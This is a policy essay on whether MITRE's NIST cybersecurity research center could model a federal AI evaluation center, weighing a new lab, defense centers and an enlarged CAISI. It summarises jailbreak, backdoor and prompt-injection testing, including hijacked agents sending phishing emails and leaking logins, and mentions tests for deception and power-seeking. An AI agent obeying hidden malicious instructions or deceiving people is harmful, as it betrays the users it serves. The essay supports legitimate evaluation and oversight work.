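# NIST's cybersecurity research center run by MITRE as a model for an AI evaluation center

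## The National Cybersecurity FFRDC and the AI testing it might be a model for

The US nonprofit MITRE has operated the National Cybersecurity FFRDC (NCF) since 2014 for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. FFRDC stands for "federally funded research and development center", a legal form under which an outside organization does long-term technical work for a federal agency. The NCF helps NIST show businesses, in fields such as health care and energy, how to protect their data and equipment with products already on the market. NIST also houses the federal unit that tests the most advanced AI models, and some people want an FFRDC to do part of that testing.

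NIST describes itself as a non-regulatory agency that advances measurement science, standards and technology. It can publish guidance, run tests and help an industry agree on a standard, but it cannot fine a company for ignoring that work or order a product off the market. Companies that work with NIST, whether they sell firewalls or develop AI models, generally do so voluntarily and can withdraw.

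### What makes a research center an FFRDC

FFRDCs date from the years after the Second World War, when the government wanted technical advice that it couldn't get from its own employees or on the open market. According to MITRE (2025), the first was founded in 1948 and there are now 42. The best known may be the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology manages for NASA and whose engineers built several Mars rovers. A university, a nonprofit or an industrial firm can operate an FFRDC. Its sponsor is the agency that funds it, oversees it and is responsible for its use. MITRE operates six FFRDCs but is not one itself. Each of the six has its own sponsor or group of sponsors. The Department of Defense sponsors one, the Federal Aviation Administration sponsors another, and NIST sponsors the NCF.

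The main conditions for an FFRDC are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's procurement rulebook, under *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. An FFRDC must meet a special, long-term research or development need that the agency's own staff and its ordinary contractors could not meet as effectively. Before setting up a new center, an agency must make sure that such a need exists and, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *35.017–2 Establishing or changing an FFRDC* (2016), that the government has enough expertise to judge the center's work. The second requirement is awkward for AI, because an agency cannot use an FFRDC to make up for having no experts in government at all.

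An FFRDC must also operate in the public interest, with objectivity and independence, and be free of organizational conflicts of interest. Such a conflict arises when an organization's other business gives it a reason to prefer one answer, as when a company that sells firewalls evaluates firewalls. In exchange, the center gets access that an ordinary contractor does not get to government employees and facilities, and to the data of both the government and its suppliers, including trade secrets. A company has little reason to share its designs with engineers who might use them on behalf of a rival, so FAR 35.017 prohibits an FFRDC from using privileged information to compete with the private sector. For the same reason, *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements* forbids an FFRDC to bid against other firms for federal contracts, except contracts to run an FFRDC. The ban need not cover the parent organization's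 other units. The center must also disclose its affairs in full to its sponsor.

The sponsor and the center sign an agreement for at most five years. After a review, the sponsor can renew it for up to five years at a time. *FAR Overhaul*, the government's rewritten procurement rules, requires the review to cover whether the need still exists, whether another source could now meet it, whether the center has kept its objectivity and its command of the field, and whether its managers have kept it cost-effective. The head of the sponsoring agency then decides whether to continue. If the agency no longer needs the center, it can transfer the sponsorship to another agency, and failing that it must wind the center down. The rules still encourage long relationships, on the ground that continuity attracts good staff.

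The rewritten rules move these provisions to a new Subpart 35.4 and keep the conditions described here. According to George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), agencies have been applying the rewrite through "class deviations", standing permissions to depart from the old text, while formal rulemaking continues. Writers on FFRDCs still commonly cite the old number, FAR 35.017.

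### The cybersecurity center and the FFRDC that supports it

The NCF is easily confused with the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a NIST program in Rockville, Maryland. NIST founded the NCCoE with the state of Maryland and Montgomery County in February 2012, more than two years before hiring MITRE to support it. The NCCoE brings together technology vendors, other businesses, academics and government experts to work on security problems shared across an industry. Some projects serve a single sector, such as health care. Others produce "building blocks", the center's name for solutions to problems found in many sectors. A project team assembles a working example from commercial products, and NIST publishes a practice guide in its SP 1800 series that shows other organizations how to build it.

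The NCF is the FFRDC through which MITRE supports the NCCoE, a government program. When NIST chose MITRE, it divided the job into three task areas. The largest in scope is research, development, engineering and technical support, which is laboratory work in which MITRE's engineers devise, test and demonstrate a security design. The other two are operations management, which means running the projects that involve outside partners, and facilities management, which means looking after the building. Federal staff keep overall management of the NCCoE, and the NCF supplies it with people and services from outside the government.

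When NIST announced its plan for the center, it noted that FFRDCs strike various balances between government and contractor control, and it chose to give the government overall management. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, another FFRDC, has more freedom. NASA generally sets the strategic goals there, but the laboratory can propose its own missions and compete to lead others, according to *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo that proposes an FFRDC for AI. Because the legal form does not determine the balance of control, anyone who wants to copy "the FFRDC model" for AI has to say which balance they have in mind.

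Patrick Gallagher, then NIST's director, called the FFRDC the most effective way for the center to work with private companies and said it would let the center be "as nimble as possible". In the same announcement, NIST promised that it could assemble engineers and equipment quickly, and that a nonprofit operator would have no bias toward any company or product. NIST made these predictions after it had already chosen an FFRDC. People now give similar reasons for an AI center, so the results since 2014 are worth examining.

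NIST announced its plan for the center on April 22, 2013, and awarded MITRE the contract on September 24, 2014. The contract can run for up to 25 years in five-year steps. In October 2024, MITRE (2024) announced that NIST had renewed it through 2029 after a comprehensive review. According to MITRE's 2025 fact sheet, *National Cybersecurity FFRDC (NCF)*, the center is the only FFRDC devoted solely to cybersecurity and to standards for securing technology. The Federation's memo ranks it as the fourth smallest of all FFRDCs.

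### How the government tests a frontier model

To test a frontier model, one at or near the limit of what current AI systems can do, for dangerous abilities, evaluators first need access to it. The developer gives them access before the public release, often to a version with its safeguards reduced or removed so that they can measure abilities the safeguards would hide. They then run dangerous-capability tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one such test, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with NIST's testing unit. The questions concern procedures that could yield either a useful material or a harmful one, and the researchers wanted to measure "uplift", the help a novice gets beyond what they already know. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. The best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly,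 and the models usually answered even when they had recognized a question as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private because a model trained on them could score well without having the skill. Finally, the evaluators write up what the model can do and what risks follow. Some findings are shared only within government and the company, while others are published, such as NIST's on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the unit evaluated in April 2026.

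The NIST unit that does this work has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was turning the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would stay inside NIST. In the fall of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The unit works through voluntary agreements. It announced the first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to its *CAISI Signs Agreements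 Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which put the number of completed evaluations at more than 40, some of them on unreleased models. The unit's current assignment, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, is to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with a focus on cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. Specialists from other agencies sometimes take part. In *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, Hsiao (2026) relayed an account that the administration had told the unit to stop publishing reports on leading models.

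### What an AI center would copy

The cybersecurity center and the AI testers both belong to an agency that cannot compel anyone, depend on companies to share what they would rather keep to themselves, and need engineers whom private employers also want. But they ask different things of those companies. A vendor at the NCCoE contributes a commercial product to a demonstration that everyone involved hopes will work. An AI developer hands over a model that may still be secret, sometimes with its safeguards off, to testers who try to find out what harm it could do, and the developer may dislike what they find. A record of good relations with security vendors is therefore some evidence, but hardly proof, that an FFRDC can handle the more delicate work of AI testing.

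The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit policy organization, has published proposals on both sides. *A National AI Laboratory* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a second FFRDC, because federal hiring rules and pay caps make it hard for NIST to recruit AI researchers and an FFRDC can offer better terms. The memo uses the NCF as a benchmark for a small first version, which would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. CAISI would remain the government's own source of expertise for judging the laboratory's work, since procurement rules require the government to have such expertise. The proposal borrows the cybersecurity center's legal form and its pairing of a federal office with an outside staff, but leaves open whether MITRE or another organization should operate the laboratory.

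In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes using existing FFRDCs rather than a new center. Under an executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for models with advanced cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it. Liu wants someone outside the agency to check this work, and suggests centers including the one that MITRE operates for the Department of Defense, but does not name the NCF. The advantage of such centers is their independence, since they do not rely on funding from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

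By contrast, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes enlarging CAISI itself into a "CAISI+", with special hiring powers, highly secure computers and a director who could warn the President directly. This memo and the laboratory proposal share the view that the government has too few people and too little money for the job, but they differ on where to put them. If Congress and the Commerce Department can loosen the hiring rules for a federal office, one of the main reasons for going outside the government becomes much weaker. Otherwise, the office may stay small however good the plan is.

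In December 2025, NIST announced two AI centers, one for manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberthreats, and MITRE (2025) said that it would operate both. Neither center's stated purpose is to test frontier models, but they show that NIST is willing to turn to MITRE for AI work.

An AI center could copy the cybersecurity center's legal form, its use of federal managers over an outside staff, its access to company secrets, or its operator, MITRE. The laboratory's supporters want the legal form and the freedom to hire. Liu wants existing centers to provide an independent check, while the supporters of CAISI+ would build up the staff and secure computers inside the government.

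## The case for an outside research center, either a new one or those that exist

The first argument for a new laboratory is that an FFRDC's operator has more freedom over hiring and pay than a federal agency does. According to the Federation of American Scientists' memo for a National AI Laboratory, people who join an AI company straight from a doctorate often receive twice the pay cap that covers nearly all federal employees, and senior researchers receive five times the cap or more. Federal hiring is also slow, and some leading researchers own shares in AI companies, which makes them harder for the government to employ.

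The memo probably dates from early 2026. David W. Jacobs, a University of Maryland computer scientist and former visiting scholar at the Federation of American Scientists, presumably co-wrote it, since his Federation profile includes its summary.

### A second research center for the Commerce Department

The laboratory memo gives no salary scale, and a federally funded center could hardly match pay at the leading AI companies. Its case depends more on what else researchers want. Many senior people in industry have to follow their employer's commercial agenda and can rarely publish, and many, according to the memo, have sought university posts at drastically lower salaries. A laboratory that let them work on hard questions and publish the results might attract people who would never join the civil service.

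That is plausible, but a university gives its researchers more freedom than a federal sponsor would. The laboratory's staff would also have to evaluate foreign models at short notice, and Commerce might not let them publish the results. If the administration told the laboratory to stop publishing, as it reportedly told NIST's testing unit, the people most willing to accept lower pay would have less reason to join.

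The argument about shares is weaker. Researchers on a nonprofit's payroll may avoid the federal rules on selling shares, but they still own them, and an AI developer could reasonably object to a tester with a stake in a rival. The laboratory would need strict rules of its own, which would deter some of the same people. The pay gap alone doesn't show that an FFRDC is needed either. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, also blames pay caps, slow hiring and divestment rules, but wants Congress to create a special hiring authority for AI experts inside the government.

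The laboratory's tasks come largely from the AI Action Plan, the administration's 2025 strategy, in which nearly two fifths of the recommendations involve the Commerce Department. The most basic task is to develop tests that compare models fairly and predict how they will behave in real use, which many current tests do poorly. Commerce could then build standards on those tests and promote them abroad. The memo gives this commercial purpose a lot of space, on the theory that foreign customers will buy American AI more readily if they trust how Americans test it.

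Security would be another large part of the job. The staff would look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change its behavior. They would test whether a model leaks sensitive data, whether an attacker could corrupt it through its training data, and whether it reveals dangerous information about topics like biological weapons. They would also advise Commerce on which models and chips have capabilities that might justify export controls. Much of this work would not require classified information, but some staff would need security clearances, for example to recognize a secret if a model revealed one.

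The memo combines these quick evaluations with slower, more fundamental research for two reasons. Nobody yet knows how to measure many of the properties that Commerce cares about, so the evaluations depend on the research. The research would also attract good people, who could turn to an urgent evaluation when one came up.

Commerce could begin with a prototype that the memo calls the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge, with dozens of researchers and support staff and a budget similar to the NCF's. The prototype could not cover the whole list of tasks, but it could show whether the center was worth enlarging. The full laboratory would be closer to the Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC with roughly 700 staff that Carnegie Mellon University runs for the Defense Department. Neither version would train a model as large as the industry's. A center as small as the NCF is worth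 considering only because researchers can run their experiments on models that companies have already trained.

The laboratory would differ more from the NCF in how Commerce directed it. The memo cites a panel of experts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that operates FFRDCs, who thought that the best sponsors set the research objectives and let the laboratory choose projects and methods. Commerce would set priorities through its contracts, and the laboratory's researchers could also propose new topics. This arrangement is closer to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's with NASA than to the NCF's with NIST. As an example of the risks of tighter control, the memo notes that the Energy Department increased oversight of its FFRDCs after concerns about how it managed them, and then faced complaints of micromanagement.

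Under the memo's plan, the government would keep its own testers. An enlarged CAISI (now CAISSI) would coordinate technical policy and oversee the laboratory. A separate NIST Foundation, a nonprofit that Congress would have to authorize, would raise private money and run fellowships. The laboratory would do the large-scale technical work that, according to the memo, neither of the other two could sustain.

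### Whether the laboratory would satisfy the procurement rules

Commerce would have to meet the conditions in FAR 35.017-2 before sponsoring the laboratory, and the memo addresses four of them. The hardest to meet is that existing sources cannot effectively fill the need. According to the memo, the Software Engineering Institute works on defense, Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley use AI mainly to speed up scientific discovery, and the NCF deals with security. It adds that university and industry researchers cover only parts of the subject and that the companies' own laboratories do not exist to serve the public interest.

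This shows that no existing center does the whole job now, but the rule requires that none could do it effectively. A sponsor might let an existing center take on new work. Whether the memo's answer is good enough depends on which tasks one counts as part of the job. A defense laboratory could probably learn to test models for security flaws, but it would be an odd choice to negotiate international standards or advise on exports.

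The memo names CAISI as the source of the expertise the government must have to judge the center's work. But a weaker CAISI leaves Commerce with more need for an outside center and less ability to supervise one. The memo sensibly recommends enlarging CAISI at the same time, though Commerce then has to solve part of the federal hiring problem before it can use the center to avoid it.

The other two answers depend on decisions not yet made. An FFRDC needs reasonably continuous support, which the memo acknowledges may depend on the congressional committees that control spending. Its operator must also be autonomous or a separate unit of a larger organization, and have no organizational conflict of interest. The memo leaves the choice of operator to Commerce and NIST, noting that many universities and nonprofits have relevant expertise and that some nonprofits specialize in measuring AI. A candidate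 that took money from AI developers would have trouble meeting the conflict-of-interest requirement.

The regulation also requires controls to keep the center's costs reasonable, which the memo does not discuss, and a mission clear enough to separate the center's work from work that others should do. The mission requirement matters because NIST already has the NCF. The memo roughly assigns security to the NCF and general evaluation of models to the laboratory, and says Commerce would have to define their scopes clearly. But several of the laboratory's tasks, such as finding backdoors, are security work, and NIST has already hired MITRE to run an AI center for the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

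It might be better for the laboratory to test models and the NCF to help protect the organizations that use them. For example, the laboratory would find out whether a model obeys malicious instructions hidden in a document, and the NCF would show a hospital how to set up its systems so that such an attack did little damage. The two staffs would still have to share a good deal of information, since the hospital's defenses depend on knowing which attacks work.

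The main objection to a new center is that setting one up would take too long. Commerce would have to publish at least three notices over 90 days, submit its plan to the Office of Federal Procurement Policy in the White House, choose an operator and negotiate a sponsoring agreement. Recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months from the first announcement. NIST took 17 months to get from its first notice about the NCF to a contract with MITRE, and only then could work begin.

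The policy behind a center can disappear in the eighteen months between its announcement and its opening. If Commerce had announced a laboratory in December 2024 to carry out President Biden's executive order on AI, the laboratory would have opened around June 2026. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

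The memo accepts that 18 months is a long time in AI and treats this as a reason to begin at once. It also proposes the prototype as a way to show results sooner. A small center would be quicker to staff and equip, but it would need the same notices and White House review as a large one, so the prototype would shorten only part of the wait. The better answer is that CAISI could keep testing models in the meantime, as the memo's division of labor allows. The laboratory would then be useful for tests several years from now, but it would be a poor response to any emergency before then.

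### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Using existing centers would avoid most of this procedure. In the fall of 2026, Mingyan Liu proposed doing so for one kind of test in the other Federation memo. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments 60 days to create a classified set of benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The Defense Department acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that specializes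 in codes and electronic communications. NIST's director is only one of the officials the departments must consult.

A model that scores above a certain threshold on these benchmarks becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize any licensing or preclearance of AI models.

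The Congressional Research Service pointed out in July 2026 that the order does not define a covered frontier model, provides no new money, and does not make clear which organizations should do the technical benchmarking. The service also warned that tests might miss important models if major developers declined to take part. It noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, which may have made other developers wonder how voluntary the new arrangement would be.

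Reactions to the order differed mostly over the NSA's part in it. In the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Brianna Rosen welcomed the classified benchmarks and closer coordination with industry as important steps toward a more systematic approach. Tech Policy Press's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objected to giving an intelligence agency the main role, because the public would not learn how it evaluated the models or what it concluded.

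The program's first months did little to ease that worry. In August, the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the secrecy of the testing framework (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026).

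### Defense research centers as outside assessors

In a memo that the Federation of American Scientists published on October 9, 2026, Liu keeps the NSA in charge but tries to stop it from checking its own work. No outside expert is currently in a position to catch a mistake. The director might designate a harmless model, which would delay its developer and waste the government's time, or pass a dangerous one, which could then reach the public without the safeguards it needs.

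Liu also argues that developers need a reason to take part. They cannot see the secret benchmarks, and when the government does all the checking itself, they cannot tell whether officials apply the same standard to every company. If the process takes up their time and earns them little trust, they may stay away, and then the government cannot test the models it worries about most.

The proposed remedy is for the Defense Department to hand the testing to FFRDCs that it already sponsors. It would work in five steps:

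1. The agencies that the order names write the classified benchmarks, as they would have done anyway.
2. A developer volunteers a model. The Defense Department issues a task order, which is a purchase of specific work under an existing contract, to a suitable FFRDC. The developer gives the center direct access to the model, under confidentiality and security protections.
3. The center's staff test the model on isolated computers. They might check whether it can find and exploit security flaws, and whether its safeguards hold up against repeated jailbreaking. They keep the full logs and the versions of the code.
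4. The center sends its sponsor a classified report. For each benchmark the report places the model above the threshold, below it, or in an "undetermined" category, and it explains the methods and the model's limitations.
5. The NSA director consults the report and decides whether to designate the model.

Steps two to four are new, but the order still determines who makes the final decision. Liu takes this division of roles from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), through which the government approves commercial cloud services. Independent assessors examine a cloud provider's security and report on how well it meets federal standards. An agency official then decides whether to accept the risk, and the assessors never have to defend that decision.

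The analogy is good on this point, but it fails on secrecy. A cloud provider can read the standards it has to meet and argue with an assessor who misapplies them. Under Liu's plan, an AI developer still could not see the benchmarks, and the assessor's report would also be classified. The developer would gain some assurance that people outside the NSA had run the same tests on everyone. But if the director overruled the center's finding, probably only officials with clearances would know.

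Liu's historical precedent fits less well. The Software Engineering Institute helped the Defense Department develop its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks the security of defense contractors, and has helped train more than 160,000 defense purchasing staff. This is good evidence that an FFRDC can turn loose voluntary promises into requirements that someone can audit. But the institute helped write the standard, a job Liu leaves to the agencies, so the precedent is not evidence that a center would resist pressure from its sponsor when testing.

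It is also unclear how much time the centers would have to test a model. Liu describes the work as a 30-day assessment before release, but under the order the 30 days of access apply to models that are already covered. The test that determines whether a model is covered has to happen earlier, during development, and the order sets no time limit for it. The centers could have more than a month if developers volunteered their models early, but if developers waited until they were ready to release, the extra step of issuing a task order would use up some of the little time left.

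The obvious objection to using these centers is that they have other work. The laboratory memo rules out the Software Engineering Institute for a similar reason, because its mission is to bring new capabilities into the Defense Department. So the Federation has published one memo that treats the institute as unsuitable for evaluating frontier models and another that recommends it as an assessor. The memos conflict less than they seem to, because Liu asks for much less. Checking a model's hacking ability against a secret threshold is close to what a defense cybersecurity center already does, unlike Commerce's wider program of measurement, standards and export advice. But if the defense centers did this narrow job well, Commerce would find it harder to show that its own security testing needed a new FFRDC.

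Liu replies that the burden would be manageable, since the centers already have Defense Department contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. He estimates that 15 to 30 evaluations a year would take 38 to 58 staff-years, including the work of building secure test systems and writing reports. That is less than 1 percent of the 6,053 staff-years to which Congress limits the Defense Department's use of FFRDCs. Liu admits that this is a rough guess, because the department does not publish how it divides this allowance among its centers. If the centers are already using their full allowance, time spent on AI models has to come out of other defense projects. Liu also asks for new money for facilities, hiring and computing, so the existing capacity is evidently not quite enough.

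The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, has raised concerns about poor oversight of FFRDCs, contracts awarded without competition, and "mission creep", the gradual spread of a center's work beyond its purpose. Liu answers that these are problems of governance and cost that do little to reduce the centers' technical ability. That is a fair defense of their engineers, but the plan needs the centers' credibility as much as their skill, and good governance is a large part of credibility. Testing commercial AI models could itself become mission creep unless the Defense Department carefully wrote the assignment into the sponsoring agreements.

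The centers take no money from AI developers, but they depend on their sponsors, and all four on Liu's list have sponsors among the agencies that the order assigned work to. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would assign the tests, pay for them and receive the reports. Liu concedes that the centers would not be perfectly insulated, but argues that they would still improve on an arrangement in which the NSA sets the standard and verifies the result. This seems right. The centers would be a useful safeguard against error and against favoritism toward a company, but a much weaker one against pressure from the government.

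Liu prefers FFRDCs to CAISI because CAISI has a very small budget and may be unable to test enough models at the speed the order requires. The point about budget is stronger than the point about speed. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, less than two years after its first agreements with developers, and Liu plans for about that many each year. Those evaluations may have been less demanding than a classified test of hacking skill, but the count suggests that the volume alone would not be too much for a government office.

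The small number of developers also strengthens the case for having the government do the assessments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) critiques a different framework, which relies on private assessors. It observes that with only about five frontier laboratories to cover, government assessment could be faster and more independent. This point is weaker against Liu, because existing FFRDCs are a better alternative than a private industry that would have to be built from nothing. But it still makes it harder to argue that the job is too big for federal employees.

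### Why the cybersecurity center is not on the list

Liu's four centers are the MITRE-run National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, and the Software Engineering Institute. Liu's list omits the NCF, although that center is devoted to cybersecurity and the tests concern cyber capabilities.

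The omission need not mean that the NCF has done badly. The Defense Department can assign work to the centers it sponsors under existing contracts, whereas the NCF belongs to NIST, which has only a consulting role in the order. Liu's other reason for passing over CAISI, that the order keeps authority among national security agencies, would also rule out the NCF, because NIST is not one of them. The NCF's experience with public practice guides is also of limited use for running secret tests on an isolated computer.

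A center therefore needs more than the legal form to qualify. Liu's candidates qualify because they also have cleared staff, secure buildings and a sponsor with a role in the process. An AI center modeled on the NCF would start without most of these. If the most sensitive tests stay classified, the NCF is a model mainly for the unclassified evaluations and public standards that Commerce is responsible for. The laboratory memo uses the NCF in roughly that way.

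Liu does want NIST to publish the qualifications that a company must have to become a trusted partner. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative shows the risk of leaving these unclear. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency set up this partnership in 2021 without clear criteria for membership. Its first members were mostly large cloud, telecommunications and security companies, and the agency's own advisory committee later told it to explain how others could join. The stakes are higher for AI models because early access to a powerful model is a commercial advantage. Liu would have NIST ask whether a company serves critical infrastructure, can keep the model secure and will log its use, and would not count a business relationship with the developer as a qualification. NIST has long experience with this sort of open consultation, but Liu assigns the work to a drafting team of five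 to ten people at NIST and again does not mention the NCF.

MITRE could gain from both proposals. It operates one of Liu's four centers and would be a natural bidder for the National AI Laboratory. The laboratory memo's two examples of how an agency sets up an FFRDC are the NCF and a center at the Department of Homeland Security, and both agencies chose MITRE as the operator. MITRE already presents its work on the NCF as the foundation for the AI centers it runs for NIST. So when MITRE advises the government on who should test AI models, it is a likely contractor for that work.

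## The case for testing AI with government staff

Much of the case for using government staff is that a federal office has to be involved anyway and might as well run the tests itself. An FFRDC's engineers could run the same tests, but they cannot commit the government to anything, so a federal office would still have to negotiate access, pass on the findings and answer for what happened next. When a developer lends the government an unreleased model, an official can sign the agreement, run the tests and take the results to the White House or Congress, and the developer's secrets stay with one organization. Federal employees also have no contract to win by testing a model, although their agency may well want a bigger budget.

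### What an enlarged CAISI would do

The Federation of American Scientists made the fullest version of this case in its 2025 memo for a "CAISI+". The memo does not compare a federal office with an FFRDC, but some of the jobs it describes would be very hard to give to a contractor.

CAISI+ would have separate directorates for evaluation, research and emergency response. The evaluators would test frontier models for dangerous abilities and for behavior such as deceiving people or seeking power. The researchers would work on making models reliable and keeping them under human control. According to the memo, this work would help the industry as well as the public, because one disaster could do to AI what the accident at Three Mile Island did to nuclear power. A good FFRDC could do both the testing and the research.

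In an emergency, a government testing center could alert senior officials directly, whereas a contractor's report would normally go to its sponsor first. Under the memo's plan, the law would make the director of CAISI+ the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council, where the president's senior officials discuss security decisions. The director could put an assessment into the president's daily intelligence briefing, call emergency meetings of the council's committees and issue formal warnings like those for terrorism. If testers found that a model due for release next week could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the director could meet with the right officials that day.

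This is the most attractive part of the proposal and probably the least realistic. CAISI's director answers to the head of NIST, who answers to the Commerce Secretary, and the memo would let the director bypass both. Other departments might not like it either. By the spring of 2026, Commerce and the intelligence agencies were fighting over AI policy, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, and intelligence officials were unlikely to have welcomed a Commerce employee who could summon their bosses to a meeting.

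The memo also asks the White House to study whether the government needs new legal powers. These could include a right of access to models for safety tests and a system for reporting AI incidents, with a power to demand evidence like that of crash investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board. Congress could not sensibly give such powers to a private nonprofit, so if testing became compulsory, government officials would have to compel companies to comply, even if others ran the tests. CAISI has no such powers, so this argument matters only if Congress creates them, which may not happen.

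The memo gives mostly practical reasons for keeping this work inside Commerce. CAISI already exists there, has agreements with developers and, in the memo's view, has earned the trust of industry and government by producing rigorous evaluations. The memo also cites NIST's encryption standards as a model for AI benchmarks that a whole industry could rely on. A new agency would have to build all of this from scratch. The memo does not discuss whether a department with more experience handling secrets would be a better home for the work.

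That is a real gap because Commerce is not well placed to do the most secret work. A summary of the Federation of American Scientists' memo acknowledges that Commerce "cannot originate" some top-secret computing jobs, and recommends formal access to secure rooms and computers at the Energy and Defense departments. Contractors run nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories as FFRDCs. CAISI+ would therefore depend on FFRDCs for some of its secure computing, even if federal employees ran the tests.

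CAISI+ would also need a secure facility of its own. Some tests require a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who steals the weights has the model. The memo proposes an isolated computing cluster that could withstand attack by a hostile government, and acknowledges that CAISI+ could not safely host the weights without one. An FFRDC would need the same kind of facility.

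The memo proposes staffing CAISI+ through exceptions to the ordinary hiring rules. "Direct hire" authority lets an agency skip the usual ranking of applicants, and "excepted service" posts fall outside the competitive civil service. CAISI+ would also use the government's special pay scales for senior specialists and scientists, and pay bonuses to people who stayed. Under the memo's schedule, it would recruit 80 to 150 technical staff within about 18 months. These powers would probably speed up recruitment, but government scales would still set salaries. Faster hiring also doesn't help if the White House objects to the people the office hires, as seems to have happened in April 2026.

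Congress would authorize CAISI+ for five years at first and receive an annual report on its performance. After three years the Government Accountability Office would review CAISI+'s work, and the National Academies, which advise the government on science, would judge whether its tests were technically sound. The memo's supporters would also exempt companies' sensitive information from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request federal records. Developers would share more with that exemption, but the public would depend heavily on Congress and the auditors to find out whether the office was doing its job.

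### What the government's testers have achieved

CAISI won the industry's cooperation with a budget of about $10 million a year and no power to compel companies to take part. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived a change of president, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since signed agreements too. According to NIST, the agreements cover tests before and after a model's release and allow testing in classified facilities. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across the government who comment on its evaluations. A contractor would probably have to ask its sponsor to assemble such a group.

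This is good evidence that a small federal office can get access to unreleased models without a nonprofit intermediary, but it does not show that developers prefer dealing with officials, since nobody offered them the choice. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the unit more money and support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of November 8. The company may trust the testers, or it may prefer voluntary tests to regulation.

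Many of the unit's public reports concern Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. The staff gave AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer, malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow them as those built on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and leaked users' login details. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

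The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 is a better example of why independent testers are useful. In DeepSeek's own results, the model performed about as well as American models that were two months old, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* found it level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. The model did worse on tests that DeepSeek had not included in its report. On a well-known public test of software engineering, V4 Pro scored 74 percent and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent. On PortBench, in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. PortBench is private, so DeepSeek could hardly have tuned its model for it.

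The staff adapted item response theory, a method from educational testing, to turn such scores into a lag in months. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model answers correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)). A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. The staff estimated all the abilities and difficulties together, using 35 models and 16 benchmarks, and then compared V4 Pro with the trend for the best American models. They had committed to the benchmarks in advance, so they could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek looked worst.

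They also reported that V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had welcomed the 2025 report by claiming that "American AI dominates", so the finding was somewhat inconvenient, and the staff deserve credit for publishing it.
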